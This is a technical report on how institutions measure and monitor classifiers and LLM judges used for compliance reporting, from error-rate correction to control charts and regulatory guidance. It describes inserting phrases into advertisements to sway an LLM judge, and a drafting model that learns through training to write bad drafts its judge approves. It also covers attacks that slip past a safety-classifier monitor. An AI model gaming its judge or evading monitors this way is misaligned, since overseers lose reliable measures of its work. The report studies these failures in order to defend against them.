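| Method | 95% margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen, with error rates from the 10,000 labels | ±0.22 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±0.20 |
| Expert labels alone | ±0.14 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 0.31 | ±0.12 |

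The first two methods make the company's estimate worse than it would be without the classifier. The best weight makes it slightly better and saves about 28% of the labelling, a modest gain from a classifier with 99% specificity. Institutions that hope to replace most of their expert review with an LLM judge should do this calculation first. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of expert labels a study needs, which reduce to the ordinary ones when the machine's labels carry no information. It warns that researchers who treat machine labels as expert labels will plan samples that are too small.

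The choice of method also depends on what is likely to change. Suppose the company measured the judge's errors on a batch in which 60% of drafts were usable, and only 30% are usable in the next batch. The judge will approve 39% of the new batch. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the old average error of 3 points and gives 36%. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives exactly 30%, because it relies on the judge's error rates for good and bad drafts, which have not changed. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. Its weakness is that it assumes those rates stay fixed when the drafts themselves change.

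### LLM judges in compliance work

Three studies from 2026 tested LLM judges on tasks close to regulatory review, and each measured something different.

*The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) tested whether a judge gives the same answer when run repeatedly on the same material. Four kinds of judge checked the output of two simulated personnel tools, one that writes performance reviews and one that writes career statements, against yes-or-no questions such as whether a text stayed under its word limit. Their verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time, but their reasons varied more. To measure this, software extracted the key evidence from each explanation, such as a number or a quotation, grouped equivalent pieces of evidence and calculated the share in the largest group. That share was as low as 19% for questions that involved counting. A judge could count 155 words in one run and 170 in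 the next, and pass the text both times. The share ranged from 35% to 83% for questions of tone and style, and was above 90% for questions that involved finding specific items in the text.

A judge that always answered "yes" would score 100% for stability, so a stable verdict can still be wrong. The unstable reasons matter most when someone has to defend the decision later. A bank that shows an examiner the judge's explanation for not filing may be showing one of several that the judge could have given. Shergadwala advises auditors to check anything countable with ordinary code and to use LLM judges only for questions of meaning. The study left out conditional instructions of the form "if X, do Y", because a judge that sees no Y cannot tell whether the system ignored the rule or the rule did not apply. Most reporting duties have that form, so verdicts on them may not be as stable.

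In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) measured how closely language models agreed with human labels. They combined 37 models with five styles of prompt and tested them on 534 labelled items in eight sets, covering harmful advice, illegal activity, personal information and similar matters. They eliminated weak combinations in stages. To pass the first test of correctness, small models needed an F1 score of 0.85 and large ones more than 0.9. GPT-4o, several open models with at least 32 billion parameters and a few smaller ones agreed closely with the human labels. Three of OpenAI's reasoning models dropped out because content filters blocked the material they were meant to judge, which could be a serious obstacle for a company that wants to screen reports of abuse or violence.

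The models are old, and newer ones would probably score higher. A more lasting problem is that Biskupski and Kleber balanced their sets, so that about half the items were violations. A judge with 90% precision and recall on such a set also has a specificity of 90%. If only 0.5% of cases are violations, as at the complaints company, the judge's precision drops to 4% and its F1 score from 0.90 to 0.08. An institution therefore cannot use a score from a balanced test to predict performance on its own cases.

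The third study, *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (Sarkar, 2026), tested how an LLM judge responds to text written to sway its verdict. Sarkar built Principle-Bench, a set of 168 invented advertisements for cryptoassets. The judge had to decide whether each one met one of two principles of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. The first says that promotions must be "fair, clear and not misleading". The second, the Consumer Duty, says that firms must deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The set contains 100 original texts, 30 paraphrases, 10 borderline cases and 28 texts with phrases added to suggest the wrong verdict. For instance, a promotion that breaches the Consumer Duty might include the sentence "Client can absorb a total loss".

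| Judge's accuracy (open model, 120 billion parameters) | Fair, clear and not misleading | Consumer Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Original texts | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Texts with inserted phrases | 0.92 | 0.27 |

On the Consumer Duty, the judge went from the most accurate of the six methods to the least. Simple text-similarity models scored 0.67 on the stuffed texts, apparently because they could not process the inserted phrases as evidence. On the other principle, a two-stage system that matched keywords first and sent only doubtful cases to the judge got every stuffed text wrong, because the keyword stage misclassified those texts with high confidence and never passed them on. This result is relevant to banks that put a simple filter in front of a more compute-intensive model.

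Sarkar also compared the judge with a second one from a different family of models, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On the original texts, kappa was 0.85 for the first principle and 0.49 for the Consumer Duty. On the stuffed Consumer Duty texts it was 0.16. Sarkar concludes that the fault lies in the model and not in the test set. The low figure suggests that models differ in how often the phrases lead them to a wrong verdict, but two judges can also disagree because the right answer is unclear. The verdict that Sarkar told a language model to aim for when writing each text serves as its true label, and no outside expert checked these labels. A human reviewer might also hesitate over an advertisement that says its client can absorb a total loss. The sample is also small. There were 28 stuffed texts across both principles, so 0.27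 probably means about four right out of 15.

The judge also returned unreadable answers for 7% to 16% of the original texts. Sarkar excluded these when calculating its accuracy, but a live system has to handle them. The judge's stated probabilities were off by 22 to 27 points on average, but adjusting them using only 20 labelled texts reduced the error to between 4 and 10 points. That would help a company that sets its threshold by the cost formula, though the adjustment was fitted to honest texts.

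### Measuring the gap as optimisation proceeds

A judge's error rates depend on whose work it is judging. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a case study in which two LLM judges marked two other models' answers to exam questions. It measures each judge by *J*, which is recall plus specificity minus 1 and is also the denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula. *J* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, one judge had a *J* of 0.38 for the first model's answers and only 0.09 for the second's. Using one set of error rates for both models can produce a confident conclusion that the worse model is better, as it did in this study. The resulting bias is proportional to 1/*J*, so it is much larger when the judge is weak.

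Optimising a model against a judge makes it, for this purpose, a new model. It differs from the old one in the most awkward way, because optimisation favours outputs that the judge wrongly approves. In the earlier example of the judge of draft reports, suppose a company trains its drafting model on the judge's marks. The judge still approves 95% of usable drafts, but the model has learned to write bad drafts that the judge also approves.

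| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts that are truly usable | 60% | 55% |
| Judge's specificity | 85% | 50% |
| Drafts that the judge approves | 63% | 75% |
| Rogan-Gladen estimate with the old error rates | 60% | 75% |
| Gap between approved and usable | 3 points | 20 points |

The correction worked perfectly before training, but it now gives an improvement of 15 points when the true change was a decline of 5. No one could detect this error from the judge's scores or the old validation study. Sarkar's stuffed advertisements show the same failure on a small scale, with a person's instructions in place of training.

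The company can detect the gap only with new expert labels on the new outputs. It can save the drafting model at intervals during training, run each saved version on the same set of unused cases, and give experts a random sample of the drafts without revealing which version wrote each one or the judge's verdict. The gap is the average difference between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. This difference is also the rectifier in prediction-powered inference, so the same labels give a valid estimate of true quality at each stage. With 200 labels per version, the margin of error on the gap in this example would be about 4 points before training and 6 after. The company could easily detect a rise in the gap from 3 points to 20, but not one from 3 to 6.

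Training should stop when the experts' average stops rising, even if the judge's is still going up. Labelling extra drafts from those the judge marks highest is also useful, because exploits tend to be most common there, as long as the company gives these drafts less weight in the averages to correct for the oversampling. Fiedler recommends publishing *J* for each system judged, and the difference between systems, with intervals for both. Nobody should use the same error rates for two systems unless the interval for the difference includes zero, but with few labels it may include zero merely because it is wide.

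Comparing two versions of a classifier takes fewer expert labels, because the versions usually make the same decision on almost every case and experts need to label only the cases where they differ. Suppose a new version of the complaints classifier flags 800 complaints that the old one did not, and drops 300 that the old one flagged. Experts label those 1,100 and find 60 reportable complaints among the additions and 90 among those dropped. The new version therefore catches 30 fewer reportable complaints than the old one. The number that both versions missed does not affect this difference. If the new version also had a higher test score, the company has direct evidence that the score rose while the classifier got worse at catching reportable complaints.

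### When the experts disagree

Every method so far treats the expert's verdict as the truth. Lee and colleagues say they assume that people agree or have a rule for settling disputes. Biskupski and Kleber used a single annotator, and Sarkar used the labels assigned when the texts were written, so neither study can show how often a second person would have disagreed.

When reportable cases are rare, a high agreement rate can hide large disagreements about which cases to report. Suppose two experts each read the same 10,000 complaints and each marks 50 as reportable, but only 25 complaints are marked by both. They agree on 99.5% of the complaints, yet each rejects half of what the other would report, and kappa is only 0.50. A classifier that reproduced the second expert's decisions exactly would have a recall of 50% when measured against the first. If developers tune it until its recall against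 the first expert reaches 90%, they have taught it that expert's habits, including the mistakes. When a classifier's agreement with one person rises above the level at which competent people agree with each other, this is a warning sign of over-optimisation.

Expert errors also distort estimates of how many complaints were missed. Suppose experts wrongly mark only one harmless complaint in every 1,000 as reportable. A sample of 3,000 unreported complaints would then contain, on average, three harmless complaints wrongly counted as misses and 1.5 real misses. The company would estimate about 1,485 missed complaints instead of 500, and recall of 75% instead of 90%.

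A second expert can re-examine every apparent miss, which takes little time because there are so few. This corrects complaints wrongly judged reportable, but it doesn't find reportable complaints that the first expert overlooked, because nobody looks at those again. To find out how often that happens, the company can mix complaints that a panel has already judged reportable into the sample, without telling the expert. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that if the expert is sure to recognise at least 90% of reportable complaints, dividing the upper limit on misses by 0.9 keeps it valid. For a sample in which the expert finds no misses, the limit rises from 985 to about 1,095, and the guaranteed recall falls from 82% to 80%.

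Two investigators who know the law equally well can disagree without either making an error, because "reason to suspect" leaves room for judgement. Majority votes hide this by giving a contested case a definite label. A company can instead keep the individual verdicts and calculate recall twice, once with contested cases counted as reportable and once without them. If a new version of the classifier has higher recall than the old one under only one of those counts, whether it is better depends on how contested cases should be labelled, which the experts have not yet agreed on.

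## How is a growing gap noticed after deployment?

An audit sample measures a classifier's error rates for one period. An institution has to keep measuring to find out whether they are getting worse, but most of what it can measure daily is not an error rate. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, distinguish monitoring signals computed from the cases themselves, which are available immediately, from those that need labels, which are delayed until the labels arrive.

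| Signal | When it arrives | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as product, language or length | At once | Familiar-looking cases that now mean something different |
| Distribution of scores | At once | Mistakes the classifier makes with confidence |
| Report rate | At once | New misses, if false reports replace them |
| Staff overrides | Within days | Cases that staff never see |
| Precision | After experts review the reports | Every unreported case |
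| Recall | After experts audit unreported cases | Cases the experts overlook too |
| Use made of reports | After months or years, if ever | Every unreported case |

### When every quick signal looks healthy

Suppose a product sold by the company in the invented complaints example develops a new fault, and injured customers describe it in words the classifier has not learned. The fault adds 1,000 reportable complaints to the usual 5,000, and the classifier scores all 1,000 near zero. The total number of complaints stays at a million, and staff check every report before it goes out.

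| | Before the fault | After the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints about the new fault | 0% | 0.1% |
| Report rate | 1.445% | 1.444% |
| Reports that staff overturn | 69% | 69% |
| Precision | 31% | 31% |
| Recall | 90% | 75% |

The gap shows up only in recall, the share of reportable complaints that the classifier reports, and the company can't measure recall without auditing unreported complaints. Over-optimisation can even improve the signals that arrive quickly, such as the override rate. If developers retune the classifier to reduce overrides, they will favour versions that report only obvious cases, so overrides will fall while vague but serious complaints go unreported.

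Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, simulated this kind of failure in a fraud classifier. After retraining, the classifier began to penalise customers for a characteristic unrelated to fraud. The simulated bank reset its threshold so that it still declined 12.5% of payments, and fraud losses rose too little to stand out from normal variation. But the bank declined 25% of honest payments from the affected group, up from 11%, compared with 5% for everyone else.

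*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay, 2026) describes a simulation in which a classifier predicted from survey answers whether technology workers had sought mental-health treatment. The researchers gradually weakened the link between one answer and treatment but left the pattern of answers unchanged. Precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and none of the input monitors gave a reliable alarm. A monitor that tracked precision raised its first alarm at step 6 of 20 when labels arrived immediately and at step 10 when they arrived a week late. When labels arrived a month late, it raised no alarm before the simulation ended, but would have done so at about step 24 had the simulation continued.

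### Control charts

A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, needs a reference period when the process worked acceptably, a statistic to track, and a limit that triggers an investigation when crossed. For the complaints company, the statistic could be the number of misses that experts find each month in 3,000 randomly chosen unreported complaints. This number averages 1.5 before the fault, with a standard deviation of about 1.2, and rises to an average of 4.6 afterwards.

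| Company investigates at | Standard deviations above the reference average | Average time between false alarms | Average wait after recall falls to 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 misses | 2 | 15 months | 1.5 months |
| 6 misses | 3 | 18 years | 3.2 months |
| 7 misses | 4 | 87 years | 5.6 months |

A monthly limit does not detect a run of moderately bad results, but a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart can. Each month, the company could add the number of misses above 3 to a running total, or subtract the number below 3, without letting the total drop below zero. Counts of 4, 5 and 4 would never reach a monthly limit of 6, but they would take the running total to 1, 3 and then 4. If the alarm were set to go off at a total of 4, it would do so in the third month.

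Aldridge and Krawciw measured the same trade-off in their fraud simulation. Their statistic compares the cost of wrong decisions with the size of the prediction errors behind them. It is high when the wrong decisions are near misses and falls when the classifier is confidently wrong. Each row below summarises 30 simulations, with 1,000 payments per batch.

| Alarm limit (standard deviations) | Simulations with an alarm within 200 batches | Average delay when there was an alarm | False-alarm rate |
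|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 18 batches | 0.4% |
| 4 | 100% | 35 batches | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 83 batches | 0% |

Raising the limit from 3 to 4 doubled the delay, and raising it to 5 missed one drift in five. Aldridge and Krawciw prefer 3, because unfair declines expose a bank to legal liability, while a false alarm leads only to a review. With a weaker drift, even a limit of 3 missed 17% of cases. Calculating the statistic also requires knowing which payments were fraudulent, and a bank learns this weeks later from customer disputes. All these simulations used invented data with one abrupt change, and nobody has validated the monitor on a working system.

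Gaps that begin in a small group of cases take especially long to detect. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) tested a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 3.8%. The monitor detected an abrupt change after 77 cases on average and a gradual one after 189, but needed 1,919 when the change began in one part of the data and spread.

Small batches cause the opposite problem. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, ran several detectors daily for 30 days on data that had not changed. One was the population stability index, which lenders use to compare current applicants with past ones. It sorts cases into bins and adds up

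(*a* − *e*) × log(*a*/*e*)

where *a* is a bin's current share of cases and *e* is its share in the reference period. The usual alarm limit is 0.2. With ten bins, chance alone produces an average of about 9/*n* for a batch of *n* cases, or 0.18 for 50 cases. Singh's detector duly gave a false alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50. With batches of 200 it did so on 1.6 days on average. Another detector almost never gave a false alarm, but it almost never detected a real change either.

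The reference period matters as much as the limit, because if the classifier was already missing a type of case during that period, those misses become part of the chart's baseline.

### Audits that grant or withdraw automation

A control chart lets the classifier keep working until an alarm. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proposes the reverse, in which software may decide a group of cases alone only while recent audits support it. The method approves payments with low fraud scores automatically, blocks those with high scores and sends the rest to analysts. Analysts also audit a random share of the automatic decisions. Automatic approval continues for a range of scores only if

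upper limit on the error rate + allowance for change ≤ highest acceptable error rate

The upper limit comes from audits whose outcomes are known. The allowance is the most the error rate might rise per day, multiplied by the average age of those audits.

In one example from online payments, 6,643 audits had found 85 frauds, an error rate of 1.3%. The upper limit on that rate was 1.906%, within the acceptable 2%. With no allowance for change since the audits, the method automatically approved 2,777 of that day's 3,267 payments, of which 41, or 1.5%, were fraudulent. But the audits were 15.2 days old on average. Allowing for a possible rise in the error rate of 0.01 percentage points a day would add 0.15 points and bring the upper limit to 2.06%, above the acceptable 2%. Automatic approval would then have to stop for that whole range of scores, though a narrower range of lower scores might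 still qualify.

| Assumed rise in the error rate per day (percentage points) | Payments decided automatically |
|---|---|
| 0 | 84% |
| 0.01 | 71% |
| 0.02 | 53% |
| 0.05 | 5% |
| 0.10 | 0% |

Using audits from a longer period doesn't solve this, because the extra audits are older. If outcomes take three days to arrive and the bank combines 30 days of audits, their average age is 17.5 days. Auditing a larger share of cases helps only up to a point. Analysts had to review 27% of payments when they audited 5% of cases, 23% when they audited 10%, and 38% when they audited 30%.

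Deng proves that some assumption about change is unavoidable, because the same scores and past outcomes could occur whether every payment approved today is honest or every one is fraudulent. In one set of simulations, the true error rate was slightly above the acceptable limit. When the bank assumed no change, the method wrongly allowed automation in up to 99.96% of trials. With the correct allowance for change, it did so in at most 4%.

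A reporting system would need a much stricter limit than 2%, because a program that never reported a complaint would meet that limit. Deng tested a limit of 0.1% on card payments. With no allowance for change, the share of payments decided automatically averaged 67% but ranged from about 33% to 96%, depending on which payments the analysts happened to audit. Deng simulated the audits and delays using public data, so the study doesn't show how the method would work with real analysts.

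### An alarm that triggers an audit

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) describes a system that uses a quick signal to decide when to spend expert time on checking safety classifiers, which label chatbot exchanges safe or unsafe. The system reads the classifier's internal state and estimates the probability that each verdict is wrong, separately for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts. CUSUM charts track how often that probability is high. Tracking the share of exchanges blocked would not work, because harmful material that the classifier passes does not change the number of blocks.

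An alarm triggers an audit of 300 new labels, which the system uses to update its estimates and correct verdicts that are probably wrong. A separate set of 300 labels tests the result. The update passes if recall is at most five points below its earlier level and wrongful blocking is at most five points above its earlier level. If it fails, the audit can grow to 1,200 labels before the team has to retrain the classifier.

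Sandoval and Topcu tested detection by gradually adding material from ten types of harm that their system had not trained on, with ten runs for each type. The monitor detected the change in all 100 runs, typically when the new material reached 11.5% of traffic, but gave false alarms in 14 of 90 runs without any change. A simpler monitor that compared the distribution of the classifier's scores also detected the change in all 100 runs, slightly later and with no false alarms. Both would probably miss the new product fault, which affects only 0.1% of complaints.

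In a separate test of repairs, 79 of 100 updates passed within the label budget, with a median of 600 labels used per case. But recall rose in only 44 of the 79, and the median change was 1.4 points. Many updates passed because the five-point tolerance was generous.

Sandoval and Topcu's tests of repeated attacks gave more worrying results. After each successful repair, they added the new material to the monitor's reference and used the repaired system's results as the next standard. Two of the five sequences ended with an attack that raised no alarm, and in one of them attack material already made up more than half of the reference. Without an alarm there was no audit, so nobody could tell how much harm the attack had done. Moving the standard also risks the gradual decline, or "bio-creep", that Feng and colleagues described.

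Sandoval and Topcu tested the full process on one classifier, using simulated attacks and single-turn English exchanges. An LLM judge supplied the labels. The method also needs access to the classifier's internal state, which a bank that rents its classifier from a vendor may not have.

### Seeded cases, parallel review and feedback

Seeded cases are test cases with known answers that the institution adds to the live queue. If the complaints company seeds 200 reportable complaints a month, a classifier with 90% recall should catch about 180, and a fall to 150 would be obvious in the first month. The company has to remove the seeds before they reach the authority. But seeds based on past complaints will not describe a new fault, so in the earlier example the classifier would still catch about 180. Once developers tune for the seed score, it becomes another proxy. Having someone outside the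 team write fresh seeds reduces this risk, as does hiding the results for individual seeds.

In parallel review, people decide a random sample of cases without seeing the machine's verdict, because seeing it can easily sway their judgement. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 online workers to label themes in conversations about public health and local concerns. Workers who saw a language model's suggestions were no faster than the others but were more confident, and their labels moved strongly towards the suggestions. Scoring the model against those labels significantly raised its measured performance.

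Simple comprehension checks seeded among the questions did not reveal workers' deference to the suggestions. Workers failed 11.6% of the checks overall, with no significant difference between those who saw suggestions and those who didn't. Nearly everyone agreed on the answers, so the checks could detect inattention but not deference on difficult cases. The workers were not experts, and the themes were open to interpretation. Trained investigators might defer less, though their decisions also call for judgement.

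The complaints company's control chart could fail if auditors defer to the classifier. Suppose that, after the reference period, the company starts showing auditors the classifier's verdicts, and they then accept half of its misses as harmless. After the new fault appears, they would find 2.3 misses a month instead of 4.6. With a limit of six, the average wait for an alarm would grow from about three months to nearly three years. If developers also trained the next classifier on the auditors' labels, it would learn to repeat the misses.

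*WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of text labelling, describes a simple remedy of showing people the model's answer only after they have recorded their own. The model's answers can still be useful then, because they sometimes identified examples that people had overlooked. A company should keep both the first answer and any revision, and measure agreement using the first. It should not reward reviewers for a low override rate, since they can achieve one by accepting every model answer.

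Feedback from the authority is closest to the target, because investigators know which reports they could use. But it covers only the reports they received, so a company can raise the share of its reports that are usable by withholding borderline cases, as the platform in the earlier example did when it raised its threshold. The authority can improve this check by also telling the company about cases it learned of elsewhere. For example, if a doctor reports a reaction directly to the regulator, the drug maker can search its own records for an unreported letter from the same patient.

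### A response plan

An alarm is useful only if the institution has already decided how to respond to it. The complaints company might adopt the plan below and give the final decision to someone outside the team that tunes the classifier.

| Trigger | Immediate response | Condition for ending it |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five misses in a monthly audit | Experts audit another 3,000 unreported complaints within two weeks | The second audit finds fewer than four |
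| Six misses in one audit, or four in each of two | Staff read all complaints of the affected kind, and those scored just below the threshold | Three monthly audits in a row find fewer than four |
| The previous version catches more reportable complaints than the current one, at a similar number of false reports | Roll back to the previous version | A new version does better on fresh cases |
| A data feed breaks | Stop retraining and send affected complaints to staff | The feed has worked normally for a set period |
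| Both versions miss the same kind of complaint | Withdraw the classifier from that kind of complaint | A repaired version meets the original standard in a blind audit |

In the example of the new product fault, the March audit finds four misses and a second sample finds five, most of them about the same product. The company runs the previous version of the classifier on the same complaints, and it misses them too. The complaints have therefore changed, so a rollback would not help. If only the current version had missed them, the latest tuning would be the likely cause. Reading complaints scored just below the threshold would not help much, because the classifier scores the missed complaints near zero.

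The company therefore stops using the classifier for complaints about that product, and staff read them instead. At three minutes each, 20,000 complaints a year would take about 83 hours a month. Reading all million complaints would take 50,000 hours a year, or roughly 30 full-time staff, so the company should work out in advance which groups of complaints it could withdraw the classifier from. Staff also reread complaints about the product received since the last satisfactory audit and file the missing reports.

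The company can release a repaired classifier in the stages that Sadeghian and colleagues describe. The new version first handles a fifth of the cases while the old one scores the same cases for comparison. The new version then handles all cases, and the company keeps the old one ready. If the new version does clearly worse, or the labels needed to judge it do not arrive in time, the company restores the old one. In this case, staff would keep handling cases about the affected product until the new version had passed.

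Sadeghian and colleagues tested their full procedure on 13 data streams, using a score that counted every error equally and subtracted a penalty for each response. When the penalty for retraining was low, removing the staged release and rollback improved the score on 11 of the streams. A company that considers a missed injury far worse than a needless report would have to repeat the comparison with its own weights.

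## What do regulators ask of these classifiers?

The law requires few of the checks described so far. Most official documents on these classifiers are guidance, which describes good practice but is not binding, and some do not cover the newest kinds of AI.

### US bank guidance

In April 2026, three federal bank regulators, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, issued new guidance on "model risk", the risk of relying on a faulty or misused model. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaces both the general guidance of 2011 (SR 11-7) and a 2021 statement on models that help banks detect money laundering, but it does not mention money laundering.

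The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* sets no enforceable standards, and a bank will not face "supervisory criticism" just for ignoring it. Regulators can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. A bank whose classifier misses reportable transactions could therefore face action for the missed reports, but not for departing from the guidance.

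The regulators expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers models based on statistical, economic or financial theory, but not simple fixed rules, generative AI or agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own). For example, it would cover a statistical classifier that scores accounts, but not a rule that flags every cash deposit between $9,000 and $10,000 or a language model that drafts the reports.

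The guidance describes four main checks. In an earlier example that shows how they might work, a bank's classifier agreed perfectly with its analysts' past filings but caught only 40% of the accounts used for money laundering.

A review of conceptual soundness examines the model's design, including its assumptions and the choice of data. A good reviewer would ask why the developers used past filings as labels. Outcomes analysis compares the model's output with what happened. If the bank counts a past filing as the outcome, the classifier gets a perfect score. If investigators examine a random sample of accounts instead, they may find some of the 60% the classifier missed.

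Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change. It would probably miss the fault here, because the classifier has been wrong from the start. Effective challenge means critical review by people with the expertise to find such a fault, the independence to report it and the standing to get it fixed. Whether they find this one depends largely on whether they question the labels.

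The guidance defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". This definition suits a loan-approval model better than a reporting classifier, because a missed report harms the public first and costs the bank money only if someone discovers it. However, the regulators also say that models used to meet regulatory requirements generally carry more risk, so a reporting classifier should get closer attention.

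The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the regulators planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Later that year, the OCC (2026) issued a framework to help its examiners assess these systems, which it calls "Super Intelligence", a term from an executive order. The framework's sixteen components include testing, performance monitoring and independent challenge.

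The framework's main principle is that stricter controls may be appropriate where failure would do more harm, however simple the technology. For example, the OCC says a simple agent authorised to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. By the same logic, an agent that closes money-laundering alerts on its own needs more checking than one that drafts reports for an analyst. The framework guides examiners' judgement and does not give banks a list of duties.

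### New York's yearly certificate

New York has a binding rule, Part 504, which took effect in January 2017. It applies to banks chartered by the state, New York branches of foreign banks, check cashers and money transmitters, but not to federally chartered banks. WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Final Rule Requiring Certification of Compliance with AML Transaction Monitoring* (2016), a law firm's summary, lists what a monitoring programme must include where applicable:

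- thresholds designed to detect possible money laundering
- testing of the whole system before and after the institution puts it into use
- written records of the detection rules, assumptions and thresholds
- continuing analysis of whether those rules and thresholds still work
- a procedure for deciding which alerts lead to a report, and who decides

By 15 April each year, the board or a senior officer must certify that, to the best of their knowledge, the programme complies, and must have taken "all steps necessary" to confirm this. Crowe's *AML Compliance and NYDFS Part 504 Certification* dates the first certificates to April 2018. According to Paul, Weiss' *New York DFS Finalizes Stringent Anti-Money Laundering and Sanctions Regulation* (2016), the required tests include model validation where relevant, and institutions must keep the supporting records for five years.

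Unlike the federal guidance, the certificate makes a named person or board answerable for the system. But it covers whether the programme meets the rule, not how many cases it catches. The final rule, as WilmerHale describes it, also did not set out what an institution should do on 15 April if it knows of a serious fault that prevents it from certifying.

The state's first draft went further and would have banned institutions from changing a monitoring system "to avoid or minimize" suspicious activity reports, or because they lacked the staff to review its alerts. The ban was aimed at one kind of proxy optimisation, in which a bank tunes its software to reduce its own workload. WilmerHale points out that it would also have stopped institutions from responding to large numbers of false positives.

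Such a change is not always harmful. At the invented complaints company, the higher threshold was an improvement if a miss was ten times as bad as a false report, but a mistake if a miss was 25 times as bad. A ban based on the company's motive would treat both cases alike. New York dropped such a ban and instead required institutions to document any material improvements they needed and how they planned to make them. A more direct safeguard would be to have experts read a sample of the cases that the new threshold no longer flags.

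### The FDA's seven steps

The FDA published its framework for AI in decisions about medicines as a draft in January 2025. Finalising the draft would not make it binding, because FDA guidance consists of recommendations except where it cites a legal requirement. The FDA recommends seven steps:

1. Define the question that the model will help answer.
2. Define its context of use, which is the model's exact role and the other evidence that people will consider.
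3. Assess the model's risk.
4. Plan how to show that its output is credible for that use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that use.

Risk in the third step depends on model influence, meaning how much of the decision rests on the model, and decision consequence, meaning how serious a wrong decision would be. In one of the FDA's examples, a model alone decides which trial participants can go home after taking a drug that may cause a life-threatening reaction. Influence and consequence are both high, so the risk is high. In another, an AI system checks how full vials of an injectable drug are. A wrong volume would be serious, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch independently, which lowers the model's influence, so the risk is medium.

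A drug maker's classifier would be high-risk if it closed patients' letters that nobody else read. Having staff read every letter would formally lower the classifier's influence, but they might still defer to its output, as the workers did in the labelling experiment described in the previous section. The FDA partly addresses this by asking companies to evaluate the person and the model together if a person takes part in the decision.

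If a model fails at the seventh step, the company can add other evidence, test more rigorously, add data or controls, change its approach, or give up that use. For drug-safety monitoring, companies usually keep documents on their procedures rather than submit them, and show them to the FDA on request, for instance during an inspection. A classifier could therefore sort letters for years before anyone at the FDA reads how the company tested it.

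### The CIOMS report

The most detailed advice on testing comes from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), a non-profit body without legal powers that the World Health Organization and UNESCO founded in 1949. Experts from regulators, drug companies and universities wrote its report *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025). Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines for side effects. *CIOMS Working Group XIV Upcoming report on AI in pharmacovigilance* (Durand, 2025), a presentation from the European Medicines Agency, describes the report as a broad framework of best practices and "not a detailed technical guide". During the public consultation, 46 organisations sent more than 1,000 comments.

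One of its examples is a classifier that decides whether a side effect is serious, for instance because it put the patient in hospital. The CIOMS group suggests that if the classifier misses serious cases, staff could review every case it marked as non-serious until the company has understood and fixed the problem. If it marked 40,000 letters a year as non-serious, reading them all at three minutes each would take 2,000 hours a year, slightly more than one full-time job.

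This remedy has people check where cases are being missed, but it begins only after someone notices a miss, and staff who check only the letters marked "serious" may never notice one. The CIOMS group also accepts that companies may reduce human checks as their confidence in a system grows, using indicators chosen in advance and experts' review of sample outputs. Those samples would have to include letters marked non-serious.

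In the report's chapter on validity and robustness, CIOMS advises developers to avoid over-tuning by settling every design choice before they first look at the test cases. The people who label the test cases should preferably not know how the model works. CIOMS also warns of less obvious overlap between training and test cases, such as when both come from the same few drugs but the company will use the model on many others.

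The chapter also explains why adding extra rare cases to a test set can make the results misleading. Suppose a company finds most of its serious test letters by searching for the word "hospital", and the classifier relies on the same word. The classifier catches 99% of serious letters that contain the word and 60% of those that don't. If 190 of the 200 serious letters in the test contain it, measured recall is 97%. If only 70% of the serious letters the company receives contain it, recall in real use is 87%. Measured precision would also be too high if serious letters made up a larger share of the test set than of the company's post.

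Adding rare cases may still be necessary, because a random sample can contain almost none. In the CIOMS group's example, 10% of the reports in a database of a million side-effect reports have a single duplicate, so the chance that two randomly chosen reports are duplicates of each other is one in ten million. The group therefore accepts test sets enriched with rare cases, as long as the company acknowledges and critically assesses the effect of the enrichment.

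### European Union law

The EU's laws are binding but cover reporting classifiers unevenly. Under the AI Act of 2024, providers of "high-risk" systems must make them appropriately accurate and state their level of accuracy in the instructions for use. Providers must also collect data on how the systems perform in use and report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days. If a system keeps learning in use, its developers must limit feedback loops in which biased outputs affect later inputs. A classifier that learns from its own past filings could create such a loop.

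However, the act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring and the sorting of emergency calls. It does not name banks' monitoring for money laundering, the sorting of letters about side effects or the moderation of online content. These duties may therefore not apply to many companies' reporting classifiers.

The act's duties for most high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses on the list. A company should check the current timetable before relying on either date.

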